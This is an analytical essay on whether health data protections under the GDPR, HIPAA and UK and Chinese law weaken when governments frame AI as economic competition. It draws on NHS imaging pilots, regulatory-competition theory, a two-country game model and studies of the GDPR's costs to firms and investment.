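# Do data protection rules erode when governments treat AI as economic competition? The evidence from health data

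## What do health data rules protect, and what would count as erosion?

Health data are information about a person's body, illness or care, such as a diagnosis, blood test, scan or genome. Hospitals and doctors collect them to treat people, and most countries restrict what anyone may do with them afterwards. Governments in the United Kingdom, the European Union, the United States and China want strong AI industries at home, and developers of medical AI need patients' records to train their systems. Ministers who describe AI as a race between countries often describe privacy rules as a handicap. Judging whether the rules weaken under that pressure requires evidence and a clear understanding of what the rules do.

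The two main laws on this subject are the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, and the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) of 1996. The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. The EU and US laws differ on who should be responsible for protecting patients.

### Why the law singles out health data

The GDPR gives extra protection to a short list of sensitive information, called special category data, which includes health data. In *What is special category data?*, the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), counts fitness tracker readings and an invoice for a series of physiotherapy sessions as health data, since both reveal something about a person's health. A single hospital appointment may reveal nothing, in which case it isn't health data. According to the ICO, health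 data get extra protection because their misuse can expose people to discrimination and interfere with basic rights such as bodily integrity. Privacy alone doesn't put information on the list, which leaves out bank statements even though they can be just as private.

Article 9 of the GDPR, *Processing of special categories of personal data*, prohibits any use of health data unless one of ten exceptions applies. These include explicit consent, as well as medical care, public health and scientific research, each with its own conditions. The care exception applies only if someone bound by professional secrecy handles the data or takes responsibility for them. The research exception requires a basis in EU or national law, and that law must be proportionate and contain specific safeguards. Countries may add stricter conditions for health and genetic data. Anyone relying on an exception also needs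 one of the legal bases that the GDPR requires for all personal data, a requirement made explicit in the UK's current text of Article 9.

A government can leave the ban unchanged and still reduce protection substantially, by widening one exception or by narrowing the definition of personal data so that the ban covers fewer records.

### One scan, from the ward to a training set

Suppose a woman has a chest X-ray in an English hospital. A radiologist reads it and her doctor treats her. NHS England, which leads the National Health Service (NHS) in England, explains the legal basis for using the X-ray this way in its guidance *Artificial Intelligence* (version for professionals, last edited in May 2026). The GDPR's care exception covers the use, and so does implied consent under the common law duty of confidentiality, an older body of English law that patients rely on alongside the GDPR. Nobody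 asks her to sign anything, because a patient who goes for an X-ray expects her doctors to look at it.

If the hospital adds an AI product that marks suspicious areas on the image, the purpose is still her care, and a clinician still decides. NHS England's *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Platform Pilot* describes a working version, on trial with two groups of hospitals in the East Midlands and the Thames Valley. Before an image leaves the hospital, a router replaces the patient's name and other direct identifiers with codes. A central hub then forwards the image to a suitable product, such as Lunit's software for chest X-rays. In the test phase, the results are not used in clinical decisions. In live use, they return to the hospital, which alone can turn the code back into a name.

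Several organisations handle the image on this route, and the GDPR sorts them by role. In *A guide to controllers and processors*, the ICO defines the controller as the body that determines why and how the data are used. The controller carries most of the legal duties, and a processor handles data on its instructions. In the pilot, each hospital is the controller when it extracts and codes the images. NHS England and the health ministry are joint controllers of the platform, the AI company Faculty Science is their processor, and Lunit works under Faculty as a sub-processor. The contract does not settle these roles, because the ICO looks at the facts. If a supplier began keeping X-rays to build its own next product, it would be choosing its own purpose, so it would become a controller and need its own legal grounds.

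Training an AI system on the X-ray is a new purpose. NHS England treats it as going beyond the patient's individual care, because it benefits other people in the future. The ICO explains in *Pseudonymisation* that, under the GDPR's purpose limit, an organisation may use data for an unforeseen purpose only if the new purpose is compatible with the old one, the person consents, or a clear legal provision in the public interest permits it. Research automatically counts as compatible, a concession that has long been disputed. Before the work starts, the hospital must also complete a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks and how it will reduce them.

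Which rules apply next depends on whether anyone could still recognise her. If the data are truly anonymous, neither the GDPR nor the duty of confidentiality applies. Deleting a name may not be enough to make them anonymous. NHS England gives the example of a local area, a rare disease and a very young age, which together can identify a child, particularly one who has been in the news. If someone could still recognise her, the developer can rely on the GDPR's research exception but must also satisfy the common law, which means getting explicit consent. NHS England accepts that asking everyone is likely to be impractical at the scale AI needs, so the developer applies instead to the Confidentiality Advisory Group, which weighs the public interest and the need for each item of information. Its approval, known as Section 251 support after a provision of the National Health Service Act 2006,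 sets the duty of confidentiality aside for that project.

She can also object in advance through the national data opt-out, which lets patients in England refuse the use of their confidential information for research and planning. The choice still applies after death. According to *Understanding the national data opt-out*, published by NHS Digital, which then ran NHS data systems, the opt-out takes effect when a project relies on approval from the Confidentiality Advisory Group, though some of these programmes are exempt. It does not apply to infectious disease control, disclosures required by law, data already released or anonymised data. NHS Digital's *Patient data and confidential patient information* counts records as anonymised if a code has replaced the name and the coding meets the ICO's standard. A training set of X-rays coded this way can therefore lawfully include hers, even though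 she opted out.

Much of the protection depends on whether data are pseudonymised, meaning someone holds the key to the codes, or anonymised, meaning no one can reasonably trace the person. The ICO's position is that coded records remain personal data for whoever has the key but may be anonymous for a recipient without it. The Court of Justice of the European Union reached a similar view in September 2025, in a case about a public body that had sent coded comments from a failed Spanish bank's shareholders and creditors to the consultancy Deloitte. In its summary of the *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the court explained that coded data are not always personal data for everyone, but that the body that collected the comments still had to tell people about the transfer beforehand. The same X-ray can therefore have full protection at the hospital and none under the GDPR at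 the company that receives it. NHS England seems to have trouble with this distinction in its own pilot. It calls the coded images anonymous to itself and its suppliers, though they come with locality, weight, smoking status and ethnic group, and it also cites legal bases for processing them that anonymous data would not need.

Coded data has other protections too. UK law makes it a crime to re-identify people from it without the controller's permission, with defences for security testing and the public interest. NHS England requires appropriate security and suggests measures such as role-based access, logs of who opened what, limits on downloading and contract clauses on deletion. Most of these measures depend on contracts and software settings, so they can weaken without any change in the law. Inside the hospital, the data protection officer and the Caldicott Guardian, the senior person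 responsible for patient confidentiality, provide oversight. Outside it, the ICO can act against both controllers and processors, and patients can sue either for compensation.

### Coverage by data, coverage by organisation

Much of this would change if the same X-ray were in Ohio. The GDPR applies to nearly any organisation that holds identifiable health data, but HIPAA applies only to particular kinds. The US health department, HHS, lists these as health care providers that bill or transact electronically, health plans, clearinghouses that convert health information into standard formats, and the "business associates" who work for any of these under contract. Anyone else "does not have to comply". HHS (2016) told app developers that a developer who builds an app on behalf of a hospital may be a business associate, but a company that offers a similar app directly to the public generally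 is not.

For example, users of ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, can link it to their medical records, lab results and prescriptions, according to OpenAI's privacy notice. The company promises to keep health conversations separate and not to train its models on them, according to Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026). HIPAA does not require it to do so. Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group, warned in an article reposted as EPIC's *OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health and quietly moved your medical records outside HIPAA* (2026) that records shared this way lose HIPAA's protection. Some state laws fill part of the gap, and OpenAI's notice refers to those of Washington and Nevada.

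HIPAA also has a simpler exemption for de-identified data. HHS's *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* covers two methods. Under Expert Determination, a specialist judges that the risk of identification is very small. Under Safe Harbor, the organisation deletes a fixed list of identifiers. HIPAA's duties no longer apply to data de-identified by either method, according to a staff summary from the TMA Privacy Office (2014), part of the US military health system. Under the GDPR, whether data counts as anonymous depends on the circumstances, and completing a checklist does not guarantee that it does.

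It would be a mistake to count these differences in starting point as losses. HIPAA never covered consumer apps, so a record that moves into one leaves HIPAA's protection even though no one has weakened the law. Americans may still have less protection in practice as more records move into such apps. Chinese law requires separate, explicit consent for the use of health information and may require a security assessment before the data leave the country, according to *Health data governance and standards* from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency. China's Data Security Law grades data by their importance to national security, so state control is one purpose of the rules, along with patient privacy.

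### Why developers want the records, and why governments call them assets

A developer who wants software to recognise skin cancer needs many pictures of moles and a record of whether each one turned out to be cancer. Those records are scarcer than the pictures because only a health system that followed the patient can supply them. Developers also need variety, since a model trained on one hospital's patients may fail on another's. They can use partial substitutes. Synthetic data, which a computer generates to resemble real records, can help in early training, but NHS England considers its use in the NHS to be at an early stage. In federated learning, each hospital trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends back only the adjustments. WIPO cites Owkin, a French-American company built on this technique, which received a $180 million investment from the drug maker Sanofi in 2021.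 Consumer products have created another route to health records. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, counted five such products between January and March 2026, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Perplexity.

This scarcity helps explain why health data is described as an asset. WIPO points out that the law does not generally protect a data set in the way a patent protects an invention. Its owner keeps its value through contracts, secrecy and compliance with regulation, so whoever controls access controls much of the value. A state with a public health service controls access to the records of a whole population, which gives an industry minister an obvious reason to take an interest. But the word "asset" alone is not evidence that anyone has weakened protections. The NHS AI Lab, a government programme for medical AI, wrote of "national medical imaging assets" in a project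 on how to share images in a way that patients would trust.

### Three places to look for erosion, and five points to check

Erosion here means a loss of protection compared with an earlier date, and it can happen in the legal text, in enforcement or in practice. The text erodes when a legislature repeals a safeguard, widens an exception or narrows a definition. Enforcement erodes when the regulator investigates or punishes less under the same law. Practice erodes when hospitals and companies handle data less carefully, or move them out of reach of the rules, even though the law and its enforcement have not changed. The evidence for the first is in statutes, for the second in budgets and penalties, and for the third in audits and contracts. The three can also move in opposite directions, as when a parliament passes a stricter law but leaves the regulator too few staff to enforce it.

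Claims about practice are the hardest to assess. The British campaign group medConfidential argues in *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) that researchers using NHS records are working around patients' choices. Ignoring opt-outs that applied to a project would be erosion. If the project used coded records that the opt-out never covered, patients have lost no protection they had before, although they may reasonably feel misled about what they had.

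Five points allow a fair comparison between countries:

1. The rule before the change, with its gaps.
2. The change that a government or company proposed.
3. The change that it adopted, which is often smaller and sometimes nothing.
4. What happened in practice to patients' data.
5. Whether official documents invoke competition, meaning growth, investment or a race with other countries.

The fifth point concerns the cause of any loss of protection, not whether one occurred. Even a clear reference to competition is weak evidence of the cause by itself, since officials may cite growth to support a change they wanted for other reasons.

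Access can become easier while the safeguards stay in place. The NHS imaging pilot is a new use of patient data that makes it easier for AI companies to work on hospital scans and sends each image to more organisations than before. But the hospital first removes the patient's name and keeps the only key linking the image to the patient, the purpose is still diagnosis and checking the products, and the law has not changed. Retention is worth watching because NHS England initially keeps images for no more than 30 days but reserves the right to change the period as the pilot develops, and could extend it without a vote in Parliament.

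In general practice, by contrast, each practice is now the controller of its patients' records, as Sana Ali, a trainee GP in London, explains in *Data sovereignty and stewardship* (2026). Its partners decide what to share and are legally responsible for those decisions. Ali objects to a proposal that would shift control from clinicians to politicians. If the proposal took away the partners' power to refuse, it would remove a safeguard, even if the data were then put to good use. Other protections would remain. For example, the government explains in *NHS England's protection of patient data* that NHS England may pass on confidential records only to recipients with a legal basis for receiving them. The written rules would therefore be weakened, but only in part. When Ali wrote in October 2026, the proposal had got no further than the second point on the list, and practices still decided whether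 to share a patient's record.

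## Why might economic competition weaken rules, and why might it not?

Governments that compete for the same companies have a reason to offer them easier rules. Lawyers and economists call this regulatory competition, and they have argued about it for fifty years, mostly over company law, pollution and labour standards. Most accept that it can happen, but they disagree about how often it does and whether it makes rules weaker or stricter.

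### Delaware and the race to the bottom

The best-known version of the argument, the "race to the bottom", grew out of American company law. A US company can incorporate in any state, wherever its offices and customers are, and that state's law governs how its managers must treat its shareholders. States charge fees for incorporation, and most of the largest companies have long incorporated in Delaware, a very small state. These fees made up an average of 17% of Delaware's tax revenue between 1966 and 2000, according to Romano's *The Market for Corporate Law Redux* (2014).

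In 1974 the law professor William Cary argued that competition between states for incorporation fees had weakened corporate law. Managers choose where to incorporate, he argued, so states that want the fees write laws that suit managers and harm shareholders. Three years later Ralph Winter agreed that states compete but disputed that this weakens the law. If a state lets managers exploit shareholders, Winter replied, investors will pay less for shares in companies incorporated there. Those companies will then find it harder to raise money, and their managers will lose their jobs when the companies fail or rivals buy them. Managers therefore have a reason to choose the law that investors prefer. Romano thinks the data support Winter.

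The effect of competition depends mainly on whether the people who choose the jurisdiction also suffer from lax rules. In Winter's argument, managers do, through the share price. A company that trains AI on hospital records faces no equally direct penalty. It chooses where to work, but patients bear the loss of confidentiality, and no market price reflects that loss. Cary's worry therefore applies to health data better than Winter's reply does.

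Delaware shows how this pressure can work. After the state's courts tightened the limits on controlling shareholders and Tesla left for Texas, the legislature passed Senate Bill 21 in March 2025, within weeks of its introduction. Previously, a deal between a company and its controlling shareholder escaped strict court review only if independent directors and a majority of the other shareholders both approved it. Now either approval is enough for most deals. The law firm Foley & Lardner reports that the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the law in February 2026.

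Khoo and Tallarita (2025), in *The Price of Delaware Corporate Law Reform*, compared the share prices of the 1,000 largest Delaware companies with those of the 1,000 largest incorporated elsewhere, starting from the first trading day after the announcement. The Delaware companies lost 1.4% relative to the others, or roughly $700 billion in total, and the losses were larger where founders or other insiders hold extra votes. Tiago Duarte-Silva and Aaron Dolgoff found no difference in *Did SB21's Changes to Delaware Corporate Law Harm Shareholders?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025). They averaged the returns of S&P 500 companies over the whole period from the bill's introduction to its signing, without adjusting for size or industry, and they call their analysis simple. Khoo and Tallarita's test is better because they adjusted for size, profitability and debt, and it suggests that investors valued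 the protection they lost.

When Delaware's legislators weakened a protection in 2025, few companies had left and the exodus was still mostly a prediction. Anderson reports in *The race for corporate America* (2026) that companies announced 36 moves to Nevada and Texas in all of 2025 and 29 in the first half of 2026. Chekroun, Bansal and Bansal note in *The Delaware Paradigm, Part Three* (2026) that Delaware was still home to two-thirds of the Fortune 500 in 2024. Critics had also predicted an exodus about a decade earlier, when Delaware banned company bylaws that shifted legal costs onto shareholders who sued. Jens Frankenreiter, a law professor, found that companies did not leave in significant numbers, according to his CLS Blue Sky Blog article, *What the Past Can Teach Us About SB 21*. Supporters of the 2025 law could reply that it kept companies from leaving, although the pace of announced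 moves rose after it passed.

### Two countries and one pool of investment

A small example shows when a race to loosen rules makes sense for a government. Suppose countries A and B start with equally strict rules on health data, and each scores 0. If one country alone loosens its rules, investment worth 3 moves to it from the other. Loosening also harms the country's own patients, which lowers its score by c. Each cell of the table lists A's result first.

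| | B stays strict | B loosens |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays strict** | 0, 0 | −3, 3 − c |
| **A loosens** | 3 − c, −3 | −c, −c |

If c = 2 and B stays strict, A gets 3 − 2 = 1 by loosening, compared with 0 by staying strict. If B loosens, A loses 3 by staying strict and only 2 by loosening. A does better to loosen whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both loosen. Neither then has looser rules than the other, so no investment moves, and each ends at −2 instead of the 0 it would have had if neither had loosened.

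If c = 5, a country that loosens alone gets 3 − 5 = −2, which is worse than the 0 it gets when both stay strict. If the other country has already loosened, staying strict gives −3 and following gives −5, so both countries stay strict. In general, a country loosens when the harm to its patients is smaller than the investment at stake. Competition in this model therefore removes moderately valuable protections but keeps the most valuable ones.

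The two countries could also agree to stay strict. *Dynamics of Regulatory Change* (Vogel and Kagan, 2002), a review of research on globalisation and regulation, describes two attempts at such an agreement. Governments agreed on how much capital banks must hold, which stopped banking rules from getting steadily weaker. The European Community failed to agree on a common tax on interest payments, because the tax made sense only if many countries joined, and those that stayed out lost nothing.

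The example is simplified. It treats investment as a fixed pool, whereas easier access to records might produce medical tools that neither country would otherwise have had. It also assumes that rules are either strict or loose and that companies can move instantly and for free. The business scholars Spar and Yoffie, whose work Vogel and Kagan review, argue that companies are most likely to push rules down when products or key inputs are much the same everywhere, rules differ a lot between countries, and moving costs little. Finally, the example keeps all the harm inside the country that loosens its rules. Loosening would be more tempting if some of the harm fell on other countries.

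*Environmental Federalism* (Millimet 2014) describes a model by the economists Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab in which competition does no damage. The model assumes many small jurisdictions, perfectly mobile capital, no harm across borders, and governments that know and maximise their residents' welfare. When theorists relax these assumptions, the rules come out too lax in some versions and too strict in others, so evidence is needed to tell which happens in practice.

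### How trade can make rules stricter

David Vogel argued in his 1995 book *Trading Up* that economic competition can strengthen rules. He called this the California effect, after the state that led the US on car emission limits. A company that wants to sell in a large, strict market has to meet that market's standards. Once it has paid to do so, it would rather make one product than two, and it gains if its rivals at home must meet the same standard. It therefore lobbies its own government for stricter rules, often alongside campaigners who want them for other reasons.

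Vogel and Kagan say this is likely when the strict market is large and a major destination for exports, its rules are clearly stricter than those in the exporter's home country, and complying costs less than losing access. The rule should also concern the product itself, because the buyer's government can check a product at the border but has less control over how it was made. They quote the political scientist Fritz Scharpf's example of steel, where a buyer can't tell whether it came from a dirty furnace or a clean one.

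*Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* reports large-sample evidence consistent with Vogel's mechanism in developing countries that export cars and parts to places with stricter emission standards. The effect looks weaker outside product rules. In *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?*, Fredriksson and Millimet (2002) tested whether California also led other US states on total spending to reduce pollution from 1977 to 1994, and found at best a minor role for it. The cost of complying also matters. The EU's ban on fur from animals caught in leg-hold traps shifted American policy somewhat, and Canadian policy more, even though it concerned a method of production. The EU's ban on hormone-treated beef did not shift American policy, because complying would have been expensive.

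The Columbia law professor Anu Bradford took the idea further. In *The Brussels Effect*, Bradford (2012) argues that the EU spreads its standards around the world without treaties or other governments' cooperation. Consumers don't move to escape regulation, so a company that wants European customers has to follow European rules. It must then decide whether to keep a separate standard for other markets, as Columbia Law School's *The Brussels Effect* explains, and if that costs too much, it applies the EU standard everywhere. Unlike Vogel's mechanism, which ends with a change in another country's law, Bradford's can work without one. Ito, Sallee and Smith (2026) support the idea. They study how product changes made to meet one market's rules spread to others, and conclude that standard analyses can substantially understate a rule's full impact by ignoring this.

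Health data fit both theories only partly. Rules on consent or coding govern how a developer makes an AI model, and a hospital that buys a program for reading X-rays can't tell from the program whether patients agreed to the use of their data. A developer can also keep European and American records separate more easily than a carmaker can run two assembly lines. Account settings, security and deletion tools are harder to split by country, so European rules should spread further in those areas than in the choice of training data.

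### Do companies move, and do governments respond?

A regulatory race happens only if companies move in response to rules and governments set rules to influence those moves. Carruthers and Lamoreaux (2016), in *Regulatory Races*, surveyed research on labour, environmental, corporate and banking rules and concluded that these two conditions rarely hold together. More often, politics within each jurisdiction produces a patchwork of different rules. Where rules do converge, governments have usually copied each other or harmonised on purpose.

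Economists have studied company movement most closely in response to environmental rules, and their answer has changed. In a 1995 survey that Millimet summarises, Adam Jaffe and colleagues found little sign that US environmental regulation had done much harm to trade or driven factories away. The estimates were small, statistically insignificant or sensitive to the method. But much of that early work compared different places at one moment, which is a weak design because a state full of heavy industry may write its rules to suit that industry and may attract factories for reasons unrelated to regulation. Researchers also struggled to measure strictness, since a written rule has little effect without enforcement.

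From the late 1990s, economists followed the same places over time, or used statistical methods to separate changes in the rules from local conditions. These newer studies consistently found that stricter environmental rules meaningfully reduce industrial activity, whether they compared countries, industries, states or counties. Vogel and Kagan's 2002 claim that strict jurisdictions had no more trouble attracting investment than lax ones relied mostly on the older studies and now looks too strong.

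Evidence that governments then loosen their rules is much thinner. The World Bank's David Wheeler found that air quality had improved in the major cities of China, Brazil, Mexico and the US after decades of economic integration. A general race to the bottom should have prevented that improvement. The political scientist Geoffrey Garrett found that public spending and effective corporate tax rates in rich countries had tended to rise as their economies integrated. Gareth Porter, who studied environmental standards, knew of no rich country that had lowered its standards because of competition. He suspected that industrialising countries enforced their standards weakly because they feared competition from one another, but he had no systematic evidence. Schneiberg and Bartley (2008) report that globalisation often goes together with more regulation.

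These findings don't rule out a loss of protection, because governments may tighten rules but still stop short of what their citizens want for fear of losing business. Comparing the law before and after wouldn't reveal this effect, which Vogel and Kagan call "political drag". The American evidence is also limited because federal law sets minimum environmental standards that states can't undercut. Swire, a law professor, argues that competition among states would probably cause significant failures if Congress repealed those minimums. The GDPR sets a similar minimum for EU countries, which can compete only where it leaves them room. No such minimum binds the EU, Britain, the US and China in their dealings with one another.

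### How framing could weaken rules when nobody moves

A government acts on what it believes it stands to gain or lose, and official language can change those beliefs. In the two-country example, official talk of a race, or competitiveness framing, can lead a government to loosen its rules even if no developer would have left. If ministers believe that investment worth 3 is at stake when the real figure is 0, they will accept a loss of 2 for their own patients and gain nothing.

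Treating AI as economic competition can change which ministry leads on health data rules. A health ministry is responsible for patients and hears regularly from doctors, while a business or technology ministry is responsible for investment and hears from developers. If protecting confidentiality isn't among the lead ministry's targets, it may count only part of the harm to patients and loosen a rule that a health ministry would have kept.

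Economic competition can also change what officials count as a cost. If they treat health records as raw material for an industry, they can count a month's wait for approval as lost output and estimate its value. The independent check carried out during that month is harder to value, so a cost-benefit analysis will include the delay but mention the check only in the notes.

The burden of proof may matter most. Suppose a safeguard is worth keeping if the harm to patients without it would exceed 3 on some scale, and the evidence shows only that the harm lies between 2 and 5. Neither side can prove its case, so the safeguard goes if its defenders must show that the harm is above 3 and stays if developers must show that it is below 3. A minister can therefore reverse the outcome without any new facts by asking why the rule still exists instead of why anyone should be exempt from it.

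This account is difficult to test. When both countries in the example loosen their rules, no investment moves, so the lack of relocations does not show whether the race was real or imagined. Better evidence would show whether developers had a realistic alternative before the decision, and whether officials checked. Framing AI as economic competition can also support strict rules. The exporters Vogel describes treat strict standards as a competitive advantage, and a minister could argue that patients share more data when they trust the rules.

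### What each theory predicts for health data

If countries are really racing to loosen their rules, each would do so soon after a rival does, and developers would threaten to leave or actually leave. The safeguards that patients value least would go first, and enforcement may weaken before the text of the law does, because that attracts less attention. But a full race seems unlikely for health data. A company can move its incorporation out of Delaware by filing papers, but a population's medical records stay where the patients are, and one country's records are not a close substitute for another's. Developers can still move their staff and computers, or buy records elsewhere, so governments are more likely to compete on the speed and price of access than on the basic ban on using health data.

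The California effect implies that Britain will stay close to the GDPR, because its hospitals and companies exchange data with the EU and divergence would hurt them. It also implies that American and Chinese companies that sell in Europe will press for similar rules at home. Under the Brussels effect, these companies would adopt European practices everywhere without waiting for their governments to act, at least where offering different products in different regions is expensive. *The Race to the Middle* (2025), a law review article on US states, suggests that rules may instead drift towards a familiar, moderate version because companies prefer regimes they already know. If Carruthers and Lamoreaux are right, the four jurisdictions' rules should stay different, and changes should depend more on domestic elections, scandals and lobbying than on what rivals do.

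If framing weakens rules, we would expect officials to propose looser rules on competitive grounds without showing that any developer had left. We would also expect economic ministries to gain influence over data protection policy, defenders of safeguards to have to justify them, and officials to scale back proposals when doctors or patients object loudly enough to make the harm hard to ignore. The EU is the most difficult case for Bradford's theory, which explains how Europe's strict rules spread but takes Europe's preference for them as given. If the EU loosens the GDPR to catch up with American and Chinese AI companies, her theory can't explain why.

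## Do strict data rules hold back health AI?

In the two-country example, a government loosens its rules because it expects investment in return. In the EU, that expectation owes much to Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank. In September 2023, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, asked him for a report on the EU's economic future. According to the European Commission's *The future of European competitiveness*, the report was Draghi's "personal vision", but many of its recommendations went into the Commission's guidelines and the letters that set commissioners' tasks.

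### The case for loosening

In his September 2024 report, Draghi called the aims of the GDPR and the EU's AI Act commendable, but argued that their complexity and overlaps could keep European companies out of early AI innovations. He mostly criticized the GDPR for inconsistency. Member states can write their own privacy rules in 15 areas, and regulators, 16 of them in Germany alone, enforce the law differently. He put compliance costs at up to €500,000 for a small or medium-sized company and up to €10 million for a large one, though the larger figure seems to come from a survey of what big companies planned to spend.

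He asked for less on health than his reputation suggests. In his chapter on medicines, he blames member states for their uneven use of the GDPR's existing exceptions, including the one for research.

A year later, in the speech *Mario Draghi in Brussels* (2025), he took a sharper tone, calling for "a radical simplification of GDPR" and citing research that it had raised the cost of data by about 20% for EU firms compared with American ones. For example, he blamed legal uncertainty for costly delays to AI models trained on public web data. CERRE's *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, supports him on this point, welcoming a proposal to confirm in law that developers may rely on legitimate interest, a legal basis that doesn't require consent. Hospital records are a harder case, because nobody can collect them from the open web and Article 9 still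 applies.

The best argument for easier access, which Draghi left out, is that it helps patients. In the RECOVERY trial, British researchers used health data to find treatments for severe COVID-19, such as the steroid dexamethasone. *Uniting the UK's Health Data* (2024), a review by the neurologist Cathie Sudlow for England's chief medical officer and other officials, credits the trial with saving hundreds of thousands of lives worldwide. Patients can also die because a similar study is waiting for records. They never learn that faster research would have saved them, so nobody campaigns for them, whereas a leak of records makes headlines. European patients could also be worse off if developers train their models only on American records. On this view, making records easy to use gives a country better medicine as well as a bigger industry.

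### What the 20% measures

Draghi's 20% comes from *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024). The paper uses a large cloud-computing provider's records of how much data tens of thousands of firms stored and how much computing they used between 2015 and 2021. It compares EU firms with similar US firms in the same industry, before and after the GDPR took effect. Two years after the GDPR took effect, the EU firms stored 26% less data than the US firms and used 15% less computing. The first version of the paper estimates that data would have to become 20% more expensive to explain the fall, and the February 2026 revision puts the increase at 22%.

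But most firms spend little on data. The firms in the study spent more than three times as much on computing, and also paid for staff and equipment. Demirer and colleagues therefore estimate that the GDPR raised total production costs by 0.6% for software firms, 0.2% for service firms and 0.1% for manufacturers. The total is still €18.1 billion a year across these industries. Draghi's report makes the effect sound larger, because a footnote gives 24% for software as "the cost increase due to GDPR compliance" without explaining that the figure covers only the cost of data.

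Strict data rules might hurt AI developers more than the average firm, since data matters more to their products and the researchers found that firms can't easily make up for missing data with more computing. But the researchers also found smaller cost increases among firms that use a lot of computing, so AI developers, which use more than almost any other firms, might be hurt less. The results don't show which effect is stronger. The records stop in 2021, before the current wave of AI, and leave out multinationals. The estimates also exclude any effect on innovation and any benefit from privacy.

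Bruegel's *Efficiency and distribution in the European Union's digital deregulation push* (2025), from another Brussels think tank, makes the more basic objection that the GDPR raises the cost of data by design, because it requires organisations to collect only what they need. American firms outside its reach may store data with no clear purpose, so some of the gap in storage is what the law intended. This seems right, but it doesn't fully answer Draghi. The cloud records don't show whether the missing data is a marketing list that a shop sensibly deleted or a research database that a hospital never built.

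### Investment and small firms

Investors' behaviour bears more directly on competition between countries. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) found that American venture capitalists became less willing to lead deals in European companies after the GDPR. ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank, reports that the study covered nearly 100,000 deals between 2014 and 2019, and that the number of EU deals led by US investors fell by 21% relative to deals in the US. *How Europe's privacy gamble is costing billions in lost tech investment*, an article on the marketing news site PPC Land, puts the loss at more than $1.58 billion a year across 24 EU countries. A 13% fall in deals by EU investors was not statistically significant.

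This is the best evidence that strict data rules can drive investment away, and it fits the newer studies of environmental rules. But it covers only about a year and a half after the GDPR took effect, so the result may reflect investors' early worry about a new law more than a lasting change. The comparison with the US may also exaggerate the loss, because any money that moved from European to American companies would lower the European figure and raise the American one.

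The amount is also small next to the funding gap that worries European governments. Bruegel reports that European AI startups raised $12.8 billion in 2024 and American ones $80.8 billion, a difference of $68 billion. If the whole $1.58 billion had gone to AI, it would have closed about 2% of that gap. The sum would probably be larger in today's market, but it would have to be more than 20 times as large to explain most of the difference.

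Older studies reached similar conclusions. Silicon Continent, a newsletter that argues strongly against the GDPR, cites findings that new entries to Google's app store halved after the law took effect in May 2018 and that venture deals in the EU fell by 26% compared with the US. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a review of research on data regulation, cites two more studies. Frey and Presidente (2024) found that the GDPR cut technology firms' profits by about 2.1% without reducing their sales, and that smaller firms bore more of the burden. Johnson and colleagues (2023) found that websites dropped small technology suppliers in favour of large ones after May 2018. The law also had benefits. According to *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026), a review of online tracking, websites embedded fewer trackers afterwards, and sites aimed at people outside the EU also cut their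 connections to web technology providers.

The evidence on patents is mixed. In a student thesis, *The Impact of the GDPR on AI Innovation*, Rydfors found no significant effect on AI patents in Sweden, Germany and the Netherlands compared with Canada and Israel. But other researchers have found slower AI innovation in the countries the GDPR covers.

If the costs fall hardest on small firms, simpler compliance would help them most. Francesco Decarolis and Cristiana Firullo, in a report sponsored by Amazon and supported by the law firm Clifford Chance, trace much of the expense to legal interpretation, documentation and monitoring. A small company that makes software for reading X-rays would gain from a clear answer about what the law requires, but not necessarily from a law that required less, which would also benefit its larger rivals.

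### Medical research

Drug and biotechnology companies had cut research spending by about 39% four years after strict privacy laws took effect in their markets, according to Koski's *Privacy Regulation and R&D Investments* (2025), which followed the world's largest investors in research from 2013 to 2023. ITIF's *The Relationship Between Data Protection Regulation and Biopharmaceutical R&D* (2025) reports that the laws included the GDPR and the main data protection acts of South Korea and Japan, and that companies operating only in their home country made the largest cuts. Companies with foreign affiliates may be able to move research abroad, as one would expect if countries are competing for it.

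The 39% fall can't apply to European drug research as a whole, though. According to Draghi's own report, EU companies' share of global pharmaceutical research spending stayed at around 20% for two decades, with data up to 2022, four years after the GDPR took effect. If EU companies had cut their spending by 39% while everyone else's held steady, their share would have dropped to about 13%. Koski's average could still be correct if small companies cut back sharply and large ones did not, since an average across companies may count them equally, but the lost research would then be much less than 39% of the total. The pandemic also came in the middle of the period and changed drug companies' budgets for reasons unrelated to privacy.

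Of these studies, Koski's is still the most relevant, because drug companies need patients' data for clinical trials. But it measures total research spending, so it doesn't show what happened to medical AI.

### What researchers are waiting for

Sudlow found that researchers often wait many months or even years for access to data held by NHS England, and that obstacles across the UK delay or prevent hundreds of studies. Researchers could use some national collections, including GP records, only to study COVID-19, not cancer or dementia. Most scans and laboratory tests aren't in any national collection. This is a serious problem for developers of imaging AI, and changing privacy law wouldn't fix it.

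Sudlow attributes the delays to several causes. NHS organisations have bought different computer systems from different companies, and parts of the care system still use paper. There are too few specialists to approve requests and prepare data. The law is also complicated, and each organisation interprets it in its own way. Her main recommendations are a national health data service with a protected budget, a single system for access requests, and common standards for secure data environments, where researchers can analyse records but can't take them away.

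The available figures don't show how much waiting times grew after the GDPR took effect in May 2018. According to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *NHS Digital data review May 2019 update* (2019), the median request to NHS Digital took about 50 days up to that month, although some took much longer. But that figure covers all requests, while Sudlow's describes the waits that researchers often face. The pandemic is a better test of the GDPR's effect. Access widened quickly while the GDPR stayed in force, then slipped back towards the old approach. English rules make more room for infectious disease, which is exempt even from the national opt-out, so the law explains part of the difference, but urgency and money probably explain much of the rest.

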